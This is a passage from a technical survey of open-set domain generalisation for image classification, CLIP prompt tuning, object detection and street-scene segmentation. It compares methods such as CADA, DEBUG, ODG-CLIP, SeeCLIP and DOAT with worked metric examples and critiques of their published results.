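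| 10 | 6 | Accepted | Accepted |
| 5 | 3.5 | Accepted | Rejected |
| 3 | 2.5 | Rejected beyond 2.5 | Rejected |

The network learns little from distant pseudo-unknowns because they are easy to tell from dogs, while very close ones reduce accuracy on the known classes. The right distance depends on where the painted dogs and the wolves lie, and a developer with only cartoons doesn't know this. If a larger change of style moved painted dogs past 4, no distance would work.

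Wang, Zhao and Chen allow pseudo-unknowns that are very far from the images they are made from. Their generator describes each numeral with one vector for its content and another for its style. To make a pseudo-unknown, they multiply the content vectors of two different numerals by weights between −100 and 100, add the results and turn the sum back into an image. Most weights in that range put the result far from both originals. Their method did well on coloured MNIST numerals, but they published no version without pseudo-unknowns, so it is unclear how much these contributed.

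### Altering the source images

Zhu and Li's CrossMatch (2022) was the first method for open-set generalisation from a single source domain, according to Jiao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Expansion and Boundary Growth for Open-Set Single-Source Domain Generalization*. It builds on adversarial data augmentation, which keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the pixels of a training image instead. Each step changes the image in the direction that most increases

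classification loss − γ × squared distance between the new and the original embedding.

If a change to a cartoon dog raises the loss by 0.8 and moves its embedding by a squared distance of 0.5, the total rises by 0.3 when γ is 1 and falls by 0.2 when γ is 2. The resulting image is harder for the network to classify but should still count as a dog, so it can stand in for a dog in a new style.

CrossMatch also uses adversarial changes to make images that lie outside all the known classes, which it treats as pseudo-unknowns. It trains a softmax classifier and a set of one-vs-all classifiers to agree on these images. If every one-vs-all classifier rejects an image, the softmax classifier should not give it a confident label.

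Hu, Gong and colleagues (2025) object in *Class-Aware Diversified Augmentation for Open-Set Single Domain Generalization* that CrossMatch's pseudo-unknowns have little in common with the known classes, whereas real unknown objects often resemble known ones, as a laptop resembles a computer. Their method, CADA, gives the classifier one "unknown" output for each known class and creates its training images in two stages.

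1. It changes a dog image so that the embedding moves away from the original, the classifier answers "unknown", and the "unknown" output paired with dogs responds most. The result is a pseudo-unknown that keeps some connection to dogs.
2. It then changes both the source images and these pseudo-unknowns so that the network finds them harder to classify, while keeping each embedding close to its original. These images stand in for known and unknown objects in a new style.

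The network then trains on all the images. Its loss includes a term much like ART's activation loss and terms that group similar images into clusters. Each known class has one cluster, and the unknowns that resemble that class have another.

The table shows averages over single-source experiments with a ResNet-18. On Office-Home, 15 classes are known and 50 unknown. On PACS, only dogs, elephants and giraffes are known. Hu and colleagues report accuracy averaged over the known classes and "unknown", which lets us calculate the known-class accuracies below.

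| Method | Office-Home, known / unknown | H-score | PACS, known / unknown | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.8 / 23.7 | 34.3 | 50.3 / 20.3 | 28.4 |
| PROSER | 63.7 / 34.3 | 44.5 | 48.6 / 31.4 | 37.4 |
| CrossMatch | 65.1 / 40.5 | 49.6 | 46.5 / 36.2 | 39.2 |
| CADA | 63.5 / 47.4 | 54.2 | 44.8 / 41.1 | 41.3 |

CADA rejects more unknown objects than CrossMatch but classifies fewer known ones correctly, as we would expect from the argument about distance. On Office-Home, the better rejection is clearly worth the loss in known accuracy. If CrossMatch rejected additional inputs at random until it matched CADA's unknown accuracy, its known accuracy would fall to 57.6 per cent, well below CADA's 63.5. On PACS, where the styles differ more, it would fall to 42.9 per cent, only 1.9 points below CADA's.

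The pseudo-unknowns' resemblance to known classes contributes less than Hu and colleagues suggest. On Office-Home, adding the loss for near-class pseudo-unknowns to the clustering terms raises the H-score from 44.8 to 53.1. The term that ties each pseudo-unknown to its original class then adds only 1.1 points.

The style of the pseudo-unknowns matters much more. With the artistic images of Office-Home as the source, the H-score is 54.9. It falls to 50.8 without the pseudo-unknowns in the source style and to 36.8 without the restyled ones. The second drop may be larger because, if only known objects appear in new styles during training, the network can learn to treat an unfamiliar style as a sign of a known class.

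CADA's resemblance is also fairly coarse. CADA had a higher error rate at detecting fake faces than PCGRL, which was designed for that task. Hu and colleagues attribute this to fine local details that CADA doesn't capture.

### Widening the known classes instead

Jiao and colleagues' method, DEBUG, alters only images of known classes. It aims to make each class compact and leave more room between classes. Jiao and colleagues avoid pseudo-unknowns, arguing that adversarial images vary in quality and often look unrealistic. Mixtures of two known classes contain features of both, so training the network to reject them may harm its recognition of those classes.

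DEBUG first removes the background of each training image. It then restyles the images, with and without backgrounds, by changing the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel, which largely determine style. DEBUG draws the new values from a normal distribution whose spread it estimates over all of training. The network learns to produce the same features whether or not the background is present.

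To improve rejection, DEBUG trains one-vs-all classifiers on edge maps, which are outlines extracted from the images. For a picture of a dog, the dog classifier gets the dog's edge map as its positive example. Both the picture and its edge map serve as negative examples for whichever wrong classifier is most likely to accept them. Edge maps contain no colour and little texture, so the classifiers have to rely on shape.

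At test time, DEBUG measures the entropy of the softmax probabilities and rejects an image if the entropy is at least half its maximum. With four known classes, the threshold is 1 bit. If the model assigns probabilities of 64, 24, 9 and 3 per cent to an image of a painted horse, the entropy is about 1.4 bits, so it rejects the image. The rule avoids the need to tune a threshold for each dataset, but half the maximum is still an arbitrary choice.

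The next table shows single-source results on PACS with four known classes, so the scores are not comparable with CADA's. The CrossMatch row gives the best of three versions. Jiao and colleagues added one-vs-all classifiers to L2D, a restyling method.

| Method | Known accuracy | Unknown accuracy | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossMatch | 56.4 | 45.6 | 43.0 |
| L2D with one-vs-all classifiers | 43.7 | 74.6 | 53.0 |
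| DEBUG | 57.6 | 58.1 | 54.5 |

DEBUG beats CrossMatch on both accuracies. L2D, which also uses no pseudo-unknowns, comes within 1.5 points of DEBUG's H-score, although it rejects far more known objects.

Edge maps account for most of the improvement in rejection. Without them or one-vs-all classifiers, DEBUG has a known accuracy of 59.9 per cent and an unknown accuracy of 49.6 per cent. Adding both lowers known accuracy by 2.3 points and raises unknown accuracy by 8.5 points. Edge maps look much like sketches, so they might unfairly expose DEBUG to one PACS domain in advance. Jiao and colleagues therefore repeated the test without sketches. Edge maps still gave an H-score of 61.4, compared with 57.7 for one-vs-all classifiers trained on ordinary images.

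DEBUG and CADA can be compared on Office-Home, where both use the same 15 known classes and the same backbone. DEBUG has an H-score of 56.5 and CADA 54.2. Their accuracies on known classes are almost equal, but DEBUG rejects about 5 points more of the unknown objects. However, DEBUG removes backgrounds with DenseCLIP, a segmentation tool built on a model trained on far more images than the source domain contains. DEBUG's H-score is 54.8 with a simpler tool that only finds the most prominent object, and 53.9 with no background removal. Without DenseCLIP, the two methods perform about equally well, so a single-source method does not need pseudo-unknowns to reach this level.

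### CLIP and the cost of tuning prompts

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, brings much more outside knowledge to the task. Its image encoder and text encoder were trained on pairs of images and captions, so that matching pairs have similar embeddings and mismatched pairs have dissimilar ones. To build a classifier, a user writes a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" for each class, and CLIP picks the class whose prompt is most similar to the image. This requires no labelled training images. CLIP computes class probabilities by dividing the cosine similarity between the image and each prompt by a small temperature and applying softmax. With a similarity of 0.30 for dog and 0.23 for giraffe, and a temperature of 0.07, "dog" is 2.7 times as likely as "giraffe". Because the softmax covers only the known classes, CLIP needs a threshold or another prompt to reject an image.

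Hand-written prompts may not suit a particular task, so CoOp replaces the words around the class name with vectors learned by gradient descent on the source images, while both encoders stay fixed. MaPLe, PromptSRC and StyLIP are later methods that also learn prompts.

*Unknown Prompt, the only Lacuna* (Singha, Jha and colleagues, 2024) tested these methods on six datasets, first with a confidence threshold and then with an extra prompt for "unknown" trained on generated images. Accuracy in the table is closed-set accuracy.

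| Method | Accuracy, threshold | H-score, threshold | Accuracy, unknown prompt | H-score, unknown prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, hand-written prompts | 84.65 | 69.40 | – | – |
| CoOp | 71.72 | 41.65 | 85.19 | 72.99 |
| MaPLe | 79.62 | 48.58 | 84.92 | 75.64 |
| PromptSRC | 79.89 | 48.13 | 85.23 | 78.35 |
| StyLIP | 85.26 | 62.77 | 85.67 | 78.64 |

With a threshold, every tuned method has a lower H-score than CLIP with hand-written prompts, and CoOp loses almost 28 points. Part of the loss comes from naming known objects less accurately, but the H-score also falls on the full DomainNet dataset, where two of the tuned methods name known objects more accurately than CLIP. Singha, Jha and colleagues report in their *Supplementary Materials* that MaPLe raises CLIP's accuracy on known objects from 54.3 to 59.2 per cent but lowers the H-score from 45.8 to 32.7. PromptSRC raises accuracy to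 60.4 per cent and lowers the H-score to 35.0.

One possible reason is that cross-entropy makes tuned prompts overconfident about unknown objects, as it does ordinary classifiers. The threshold may also be a poor fit for the tuned models' probabilities. The two causes are hard to separate without AUROC or OSCR results.

The unknown prompt reverses the damage, raising MaPLe's H-score on DomainNet from 32.7 to 53.2 while accuracy stays almost the same. This is good evidence for training with an explicit unknown class, although the change also removes the threshold. The benefit over plain CLIP is smaller, with the four tuned methods that use an unknown prompt beating it by 4 to 9 points of H-score over the six datasets.

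### A prompt for "unknown"

Singha and colleagues' own method, ODG-CLIP, generates its pseudo-unknowns with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model. The model starts with random noise and removes it in small steps, guiding the image towards what a positive prompt describes and away from what a negative prompt lists. For a sketch domain, the positive prompt describes a sketch of an unknown class, and the negative prompt lists the known classes. ODG-CLIP discards nearly uniform images and trains its prompt for the unknown class on the rest, treating them as one additional class.

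Every ODG-CLIP prompt also contains a vector that describes the style of the input image. ODG-CLIP calculates this vector from the mean and standard deviation of the image's embedding, so it can adjust the prompts to a style it has never seen.

Another part of the method adds information about a candidate class to the image. To test whether a painting shows a dog, ODG-CLIP forms one prompt with the style and the class "dog" and another with the style only. The difference between their embeddings should describe what is specific to dogs. The system enlarges this difference to the size of the image and adds it as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue. A small layer reduces the four channels to three so that CLIP's fixed image encoder can process them. With six known classes, the encoder processes each image seven times, once for each known class and once for "unknown". A consistency loss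 trains the difference vectors for a class to be similar in all source domains.

ODG-CLIP averages 94.23 per cent accuracy and an H-score of 90.84 across the six datasets. Its ablations cover four of them: PACS, Office-Home, Mini-DomainNet and Multi-Dataset, which combines several image collections. The averages below are calculated from the published H-scores.

| Version | Average H-score |
|---|---|
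| Full ODG-CLIP | 95.1 |
| Pseudo-unknowns from blended pairs of images (CuMix) | 90.5 |
| Diffusion without the negative prompt | 88.6 |
| Pseudo-unknowns from an adversarial generator (OpenGAN) | 87.9 |
| No class channel or consistency loss | 83.6 |

The class channel and its consistency loss contribute more to ODG-CLIP's performance than the choice of pseudo-unknowns does. Without the channel and loss, ODG-CLIP is hardly better than PromptSRC with an unknown prompt, which averages 83.0 on the same datasets. The unknown prompt highlighted in the paper's title does not alone explain ODG-CLIP's lead over the other methods that use one.

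Diffusion without the negative prompt did worse than simple blends of two images. Singha and colleagues explain that Stable Diffusion then kept producing known classes, such as persons and guitars on PACS, so the network had to learn to reject objects it should recognise.

This example describes persons as a known class, but in ODG-CLIP's published class split for PACS, guitar is known and person is the only unknown class. The description may be a slip in the text. If the negative prompt lists only the six known classes, it does not prevent pictures of persons, and the network may train on images of the class that is supposed to be new at test time. If the prompt does include "person", the experimenters used the name of the unknown class in training. Until someone checks the generated images, ODG-CLIP's H-score of 99.7 on PACS is weak evidence that it can reject classes it has never seen.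 CLIP's pretraining also raises the question of whether the unknown classes are new to the model.

Hu and colleagues retested ODG-CLIP with a single source domain. Its H-score on Office-Home was 53.0, slightly below CADA's 54.2 and far below the 96.1 that Singha and colleagues report with three source domains. The two tests withhold different classes, and ODG-CLIP cannot learn consistency across styles from one domain. Even so, 53.0 is lower than the 63.6 that plain CLIP reaches in Singha and colleagues' Office-Home test without training on the source images. Hu and colleagues may therefore not have obtained ODG-CLIP's best performance in the retest.

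OSLoPrompt (Gupta, Singha and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to cases where each class has only a few labelled images, so prompts can easily fit accidental details such as a background. It also trains on generated pseudo-unknowns. *The Finer the Better* (Wang and colleagues) cites OSLoPrompt to support the claim that both very distant and very close pseudo-unknowns bias a model.

### Unknowns that differ only in detail

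Wang and colleagues argue that ODG-CLIP's pseudo-unknowns are too different from the known classes. If "cat" is a known class, training on a generated desk does little to help the network reject a tiger. Their method, SeeCLIP, tries to generate images that look like a known class overall but differ in important details.

It first has to find those details. CLIP's image encoder divides an image into patches and produces an embedding fᵢ for each. SeeCLIP learns four query vectors q per class and shares them across the source domains. Each query assigns a weight to every patch,

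wᵢ = exp(q · fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · fⱼ),

and the weighted average of the patches is a semantic token. If three patches have dot products of 2, 1 and 0 with a query, their weights are 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so the token mostly describes the first patch. In the published examples, the queries for dogs focus on ears, nose and mouth, although no one labelled these parts.

The prompt for a known class consists of a domain token, the four semantic tokens and the class name. The unknown prompt has the same domain token, with three freely learned vectors in place of the semantic tokens and a learned label in place of the class name.

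Two losses are meant to keep the unknown prompt near the known classes but separate from them. The cohesion loss is the squared distance between the unknown prompt's embedding and the average embedding of the known prompts. It pulls "unknown" towards the centre of the known classes. The repulsion loss is supposed to push it away from the known images, but the published formula is

repulsion loss = Σ꜀ max(0, 0.2 − similarity between the unknown prompt and images of class c).

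This does the opposite. At a similarity of 0.3 the loss is zero, and at 0.1 it is 0.1, so training would raise any similarity below 0.2. Swapping the two terms inside the brackets would produce the intended effect. Removing this loss lowers the H-score by 1.6 points on average, which suggests but does not prove that the program used a corrected version.

SeeCLIP's third main loss pulls each image towards the prompt for its own class and away from the others. As printed, it compares the image only with the known classes. The formulas therefore do not show how the pseudo-unknown images enter training, so reproducing SeeCLIP requires its code. If the code followed the formulas exactly, both the cohesion loss and the repulsion loss would pull the unknown prompt towards the known classes, and no other term would push it away.

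To make the pseudo-unknowns, SeeCLIP adds a little random noise to the semantic tokens of a known image. It passes the altered tokens to Stable Diffusion with a positive prompt for an unknown class in the source style. A negative prompt lists the known classes, as in ODG-CLIP. A token that described a dog's ears might now describe slightly different ears, while the rest of the animal stays similar.

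SeeCLIP averages 97.05 per cent accuracy and an H-score of 95.66 over five datasets, all those used for ODG-CLIP except Digits-DG. Wang and colleagues claim improvements of about 3 points in accuracy and 5 in H-score, but they compare SeeCLIP's averages with the other methods' averages over all six datasets. The next table uses the same five datasets for every method.

| Method | Accuracy | H-score |
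|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.16 | 70.89 |
| CoOp | 74.36 | 43.01 |
| MaPLe | 81.43 | 49.53 |
| MaPLe with an unknown prompt | 85.92 | 77.60 |
| ODG-CLIP | 94.77 | 93.36 |
| SeeCLIP | 97.05 | 95.66 |

On this basis, SeeCLIP leads ODG-CLIP by about 2.3 points on each measure.

The closer pseudo-unknowns seem to help a little. When Wang and colleagues gave SeeCLIP the images from ODG-CLIP's generator, the H-score fell by 0.2 to 2.2 points across four datasets, or 1.5 on average. The average drop is about two thirds of SeeCLIP's lead over ODG-CLIP on those datasets. With CuMix's blended images, the H-score fell by 5.8 points on average. The quality of the generated images therefore matters, but once a diffusion model avoids the known classes, moving its images closer to them brings only a small gain.

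Most of the improvement over plain CLIP comes without generated images. On the same four datasets, the semantic tokens and the two losses for the unknown prompt raise CLIP's average H-score from 70.4 to 93.5, and adding the diffusion images raises it to 97.2.

None of these results directly tests the claim that SeeCLIP is better at rejecting unknown objects that closely resemble known ones. Wang and colleagues say the gains are largest on Office-Home, which has many similar household objects. But SeeCLIP's lead over ODG-CLIP in H-score is about the same on Office-Home (2.9 points) as on VLCS (3.0 points). In Singha's split of VLCS, the known classes are bird, car, chair and dog, and the only unknown class is person. A more convincing test would report rejection rates separately for similar and dissimilar unknown classes, such as tigers and desks when cat is a known class.

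## Object detection and semantic segmentation

The classifiers discussed so far receive an image of one object and only have to name or reject it. A car's camera records many objects at once. An object detector draws a box around each one and labels it, and a semantic segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel.

### Three outcomes for an unknown object

A detector generates many candidate boxes, gives each a label and a confidence score, and drops those that seem to contain only background. An unknown object can therefore be marked "unknown", labelled as a known class, or given no box. For a self-driving car, missing a cow on the road may be worse than labelling it a horse, because the car would probably brake for a horse.

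Training can teach a detector to overlook unknown objects. Experimenters usually create unknown classes by deleting their labels, but the objects often stay in the training images, so the detector may already have seen "unknown" objects without labels. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, warn that the detector may then learn to treat these objects as background.

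Segmentation of street scenes leaves little background in which an unknown object could be overlooked, since almost every pixel belongs to a class such as road, building or sky. If cows are not a known class, a network without an "unknown" output has to give a cow's pixels known labels, and it may label some of them as road.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a test set contains 50 unknown objects. A detector marks 15 of them "unknown", gives 10 a known-class label and misses the other 25. It also wrongly marks 15 other boxes "unknown". Finally, it gives known-class labels to 100 boxes that contain no unknown objects, and 80 of these labels are correct.

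- **Absolute open-set error (A-OSE)** is the number of boxes that contain an unknown object but carry a known label. Here it is 10.
- **Wilderness Impact (WI)** measures how much these boxes reduce precision, the share of known-class boxes that are correct. Precision is 80/100 without them and 80/110 with them. WI is the first value divided by the second, minus one, which gives 0.10. This equals A-OSE divided by the 100 other known-class boxes.
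- **Unknown recall** is the share of unknown objects that the detector finds and marks "unknown", 15/50 or 30 per cent.
- **Unknown precision** is the share of "unknown" boxes that are correct, 15/30 or 50 per cent.

A predicted box counts as a correct detection only if it overlaps the object's true box enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the two boxes divided by the area they cover together. *Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection* (2023) requires an IoU of 0.5 for unknown objects.

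Average precision for unknowns (AP) combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. For example, in a smaller test with four unknown objects, a detector marks five boxes "unknown", and only the most confident and third most confident are correct. Precision is 1 at the first correct box and 2/3 at the second correct one, and the two missed objects contribute zero. The average precision is (1 + 0.67 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.42. Mean average precision (mAP) is the same measure averaged over the known classes.

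A detector can score well on A-OSE and WI by missing unknown objects. If another detector mislabelled five of the 50 unknown objects as known classes and missed the other 45, its A-OSE would be 5 and its WI about 0.05. It would beat the detector above on both measures despite identifying none of the objects as unknown. Hosoya and colleagues add that both measures depend on a chosen threshold. Earlier studies compute A-OSE from boxes with a confidence of at least 0.05 and WI at a recall of 80 per cent, and the ranking of methods changes with the threshold.

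A-OSE also grows with the size of the test set, so *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) divides it by the number of labelled unknown objects, which gives 20 per cent in the first example. The resulting rate is close to open-space risk, but it still does not count overlooked objects as errors.

AP for unknowns avoids these problems but requires a decision about what counts as an object. In an example from Hosoya and colleagues, a detector that marks a car's tyre "unknown" loses precision if the test labels don't include tyres. They therefore restrict unknown classes to a known broader category, such as new animals for an animal detector. In tests of this kind, three specialised methods that had done well on A-OSE and WI had no better AP for unknowns than an ordinary detector with a simple uncertainty score.

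### ART on drawn and painted scenes

Chen and colleagues trained ART's detector on photographs from Pascal VOC and tested it on clip art, watercolours and comics. The datasets share six classes, and only "person" is unknown. ORE and OpenDet are earlier open-set detectors. The H-score here combines mAP on known classes with AP on the unknown class.

| Target | Method | WI | A-OSE | Known mAP | Unknown AP | H-score |
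|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | ORE | 17.3 | 876 | 37.7 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Clipart | OpenDet | 14.2 | 300 | 32.7 | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| Clipart | ART | 11.7 | 317 | 35.8 | 10.2 | 15.9 |
| Watercolor | ORE | 28.4 | 3,216 | 19.8 | 13.5 | 16.1 |
| Watercolor | OpenDet | 14.9 | 1,944 | 19.2 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| Watercolor | ART | 19.7 | 944 | 20.8 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| Comic | ORE | 23.1 | 2,242 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
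| Comic | OpenDet | 15.2 | 744 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Comic | ART | 13.2 | 596 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 8.0 |

ART has the best H-score on Clipart and Comic, but all the scores are low. On Comic, the mAP for known classes is only about 7, so the detector barely works there even without unknown objects.

On Watercolor, ART makes fewer than half as many open-set errors as OpenDet but has a higher WI. The two measures probably rank the methods differently because they use different thresholds. On average, ART improves on OpenDet by 1.5 points of known mAP and 1.8 points of unknown AP. Chen and colleagues report these as gains over the previous best method, but ORE's average known mAP is 0.3 points higher than ART's.

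In the ablation, removing the activation loss more than quadruples A-OSE on all three targets, for example from 317 to 1,363 on Clipart. The other parts help less consistently. On Watercolor, removing smoothing raises the H-score from 17.6 to 20.2, and removing the test-time step raises it to 19.2. Averaged over the three targets, however, ART without the test-time step scores 11.1, slightly below OpenDet's 11.6, so its lead over OpenDet depends on adjusting predictions at test time.

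"Person" is also an unusual choice of unknown class. People appear in many Pascal VOC photographs, and Chen and colleagues do not mention removing those photographs from the training set. If the people stayed in the images without labels, the detector may have learned to ignore them. The test would then measure how well ART overcomes that training rather than how well it detects objects the detector has never seen.

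### ASGS: learning from groups of samples

*ASGS* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) addresses open-set detection from a single source domain without adapting to the target. It first looks for samples that probably belong to unknown classes, using non-parametric techniques, which do not assume that the embeddings follow a particular distribution.

The method then searches for subgraphs. A graph represents items as nodes and the relations between them as edges, and a subgraph contains some of those nodes and edges. The method adapts the selection to the data and extracts features from the structure of the whole group. The rationale is that a change of style may alter a single embedding more than its relations to others. The method also uses contrastive learning, which pulls embeddings of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. As in DEBUG, compact known classes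 leave more room for unknown objects.

*Decompose and Attribute* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, cites ASGS as an example of training an "unknown" output on pseudo-labels, which are labels the method itself assigns. They consider this unreliable when the domain changes, because wrong pseudo-labels train the detector to make mistakes.

### DOAT: separating style from structure

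DOAT estimates whether a box contains any object at all. It builds on Deformable DETR, a detector with a fixed set of vectors, called queries, that can each produce one box.

DOAT first applies a wavelet transform to the network's feature maps. For a 2 × 2 block with values a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the low-frequency component is (a + b + c + d)/2. Three high-frequency components measure the differences between the left and right columns, given by (−a + b − c + d)/2, between the top and bottom rows, and between the two diagonals.

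Suppose both rows of a block contain the values 2 and 6, as they might at a vertical edge. The low-frequency component is 8 and the left–right component is 4. Adding 3 to all four values raises the low-frequency component to 14 but leaves the left–right component at 4. A uniform shift therefore affects only the low frequencies, which DOAT treats as style. However, fog reduces contrast, which might halve all the values and so halve the left–right component too. The separation is therefore only approximate.

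DOAT simulates new domains by changing the mean and standard deviation of the low-frequency features. It selects source styles that differ strongly from one another and mixes their statistics with random positive weights that add up to one. This keeps the new styles realistic, but it also keeps each channel's mean within the range already present in the source. A detector trained on daytime streets will get new mixtures of daytime styles, which may not prepare it for night scenes.

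The high-frequency components help to find unknown objects. Objects tend to have clear outlines, so DOAT measures the high-frequency energy inside each box. Buildings and trees have strong textures too, so it also compares each query with a prototype, an average of the queries matched to known objects. The training target for the objectness score is

objectness target = exp(−distance to the prototype / τ) × normalised energy,

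with τ = 1. For an energy of 0.8, the target is 0.65 at a distance of 0.2 and 0.24 at a distance of 1.2. An unknown object with a clear outline can thus get a low target because it does not resemble the known objects. This could make DOAT better at finding a new kind of vehicle than a fallen branch.

The final probability of a class is the objectness score multiplied by the probability of that class given that an object is present. A box with high objectness but a low probability for every known class is presumably marked "unknown", though Yuan and colleagues do not state the rule.

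### How many unknown objects the detectors find

Yuan and colleagues leave ASGS out of DOAT's results. The table combines the two studies' results because their published scores for the other methods are identical on the Clipart and BDD100K tests. The original version of SOMA, from *Novel Scenes & Classes* (Li, Guo and Yuan, 2023), adapts to unlabelled target images. Models are trained on Pascal VOC for the Clipart test, which has six unknown classes, and on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, for the BDD100K test, which has three.

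| Target | Method | Known mAP | Unknown recall | WI | A-OSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | Deformable DETR | 18.3 | 0.0 | 6.06 | 4,567 |
| Clipart | SOMA | 15.2 | 26.6 | 7.20 | 3,966 |
| Clipart | ASGS | 21.7 | 25.1 | 6.05 | 3,061 |
| Clipart | DOAT | 23.6 | 34.9 | 5.99 | 2,450 |
| BDD100K | Deformable DETR | 13.2 | 0.0 | 0.133 | 956 |
| BDD100K | SOMA | 8.2 | 1.2 | 0.163 | 764 |
| BDD100K | ASGS | 13.6 | 1.8 | 0.126 | 600 |
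| BDD100K | DOAT | 13.6 | 1.8 | 0.129 | 608 |

DOAT is clearly ahead on Clipart. On BDD100K it is level with ASGS, and both find fewer than 2 per cent of the unknown objects. PROB, a 2023 detector that also estimates objectness, matches them at 1.8 per cent. Yuan and colleagues attribute DOAT's weak result on BDD100K to poor light, motion blur and small objects, which weaken the outlines it relies on.

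The table also shows that WI can be misleading. Deformable DETR never labels anything "unknown", yet its WI is lower than SOMA's on both targets.

Yuan and colleagues also tested DOAT on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds artificial fog to the Cityscapes scenes. DOAT had the highest unknown recall in all 12 settings, but its recall was only 4.3 to 11.5 per cent. The change of domain is not the only cause of such low recall, because SOMA found only 4.5 to 11.6 per cent of the unknown objects, depending on the task, when Li, Guo and Yuan tested it without any domain shift in their supplementary results.

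In an ablation of DOAT's two main parts on one of the foggy settings, removing the objectness estimate lowers unknown recall from 10.2 per cent to almost zero. Removing the frequency split lowers it to 7.4 per cent and known mAP from 38.3 to 34.6. The choice of styles matters less. On BDD100K, random mixing has a higher known mAP than selecting strongly differing styles, 13.66 against 13.53, although Yuan and colleagues describe their selection as consistently better.

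Better test data are hard to find because, according to *ODOV* (2026), large detection datasets cover either many classes or many domains, but not both. The labelled objects in the driving datasets are mostly pedestrians and vehicles, so experimenters can withhold only a few familiar classes.

### ART on street scenes

For segmentation, Chen and colleagues trained on computer-game images from GTA5 and tested on real photographs from Cityscapes. Of the 19 shared classes, 10 are known and the other 9, including riders and bicycles, are unknown. The table also includes mean IoU (mIoU), which is IoU averaged over classes. A class's IoU is the number of pixels correctly labelled as that class, divided by the number that belong to it, are labelled as it, or both. Known accuracy is calculated here from the published average over all classes.

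| Method | Known accuracy | Unknown accuracy | mIoU | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.6 | 27.6 | 48.2 | 39.4 |
| One Ring-S | 54.0 | 72.5 | 41.0 | 61.9 |
| ART, training half only | 52.3 | 78.5 | 42.6 | 62.6 |
| Full ART | 55.5 | 73.2 | 43.3 | 63.1 |

These H-scores are much higher than those for detection, partly because a segmentation network need not find and outline separate objects. ART scores only 1.2 points higher than One Ring-S.

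The test-time step adds 0.5 points to the H-score but lowers unknown accuracy from 78.5 to 73.2 per cent, much as it did on Office-Home. Per-pixel accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model recognises individual objects, since a bus close to the camera can cover more pixels than dozens of distant bicycles.

Unknown classes remain difficult to segment even with access to target images. *In defense of the two-stage framework for open-set domain adaptive semantic segmentation* (2026) reports that networks learn known classes faster than unknown ones during adaptation, which leaves the unknown ones poorly learned.

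### Generated street scenes with both shifts

*Generalize or Detect?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a network to handle one kind of shift, domain or category, makes it worse at handling the other in street scenes. All networks below were trained on Cityscapes. ACDC-POC contains 200 images taken in bad weather and at night, with unknown objects added by a generative model, and MUAD contributes 240 fully synthetic images. RuleAug and RobustNet are domain generalisation methods, while PEBAL is designed to detect unknown objects.

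AP measures how well the network's uncertainty separates unknown pixels from known ones. Studies of this kind usually treat unknown pixels as the positives, so FPR95 is the share of known pixels wrongly flagged as unknown when the network detects 95 per cent of the unknown ones.

| Method | ACDC-POC: AP | FPR95 | mIoU | MUAD: AP | FPR95 | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.9 | 55.5 | 46.9 | 1.3 | 72.8 | 29.5 |
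| RuleAug | 2.1 | 72.8 | 48.6 | 1.0 | 81.1 | 29.4 |
| RobustNet | 4.4 | 62.7 | 47.4 | 2.3 | 58.6 | 32.2 |
| PEBAL | 20.7 | 14.4 | 45.6 | 7.8 | 47.6 | 29.1 |
| Gao and colleagues | 82.4 | 1.0 | 54.1 | 36.1 | 18.7 | 31.3 |

On ACDC-POC, RuleAug and PEBAL each improve one task and harm the other, as expected. RobustNet is an exception on MUAD, where it improves all three measures.

Gao and colleagues train their model on generated scenes. They paste the outline of an unknown object into the label map of a Cityscapes image, and a diffusion model generates a new image from that map and a text prompt specifying the place, time and weather. Known and unknown objects therefore appear in the same new style, and the unknown object does not stand out as a pasted patch. A filter removes images in which the diffusion model failed to generate the unknown object or generated a known one instead.

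Training then pushes the uncertainty of unknown pixels above that of known pixels by at least a set margin, whether the known pixels come from an original or a generated image. Another term limits how much a known pixel's uncertainty may rise when its style changes. Suppose the margin is 3 and the uncertainties are 1 for a car in the original image, 3 for the restyled car and 5 for an unknown animal. The gap between the animal and the original car is 4, which is enough, but the gap to the restyled car is only 2, so the loss pushes these two apart. The network first learns the uncertainty function with its features fixed, then adjusts the features as well.

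Generating new objects and new styles together seems to help. In a test with a stronger network on 60 real photographs of road anomalies, AP was 83.7 when the generated images contained only new objects. It rose to 87.6 when separate images added new styles, and to 90.2 when one generation step produced both. This agrees with CADA's classification results, where restyled pseudo-unknowns were also important.

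Error rates are still substantial. On MUAD, catching 95 per cent of unknown pixels means also flagging almost a fifth of the known ones as unknown. The same figure on ACDC-POC is 1 per cent, but at the resolution of the original ACDC images that would be about 20,000 pixels per image.

*DriveOSS* (2026) extends the task to 3D points from driving scenes, with 19 known classes and one for outliers. Its main measure, open-IoU, lowers a known class's score when a network labels unknown objects as that class or rejects points that belong to it. Suppose 100 points belong to the road, and a network labels 90 of them correctly but also labels 5 points from other known classes as road. The IoU is 90/105, or 86 per cent. If the network also labels 20 points of an unknown object as road, the open-IoU falls to 90/125, or 72 per cent. Rejecting 10 of the correct road points would lower it further, to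 64 per cent. The benchmark sets the rejection threshold on a validation set and keeps it for the test, which is stricter than choosing the best threshold afterwards.

### Naming new classes instead of rejecting them

In *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation*, Zhao, Zang and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to name new classes from a list of words. They train on seven classes, such as road, person and car, and test on up to 58 classes in other driving datasets.

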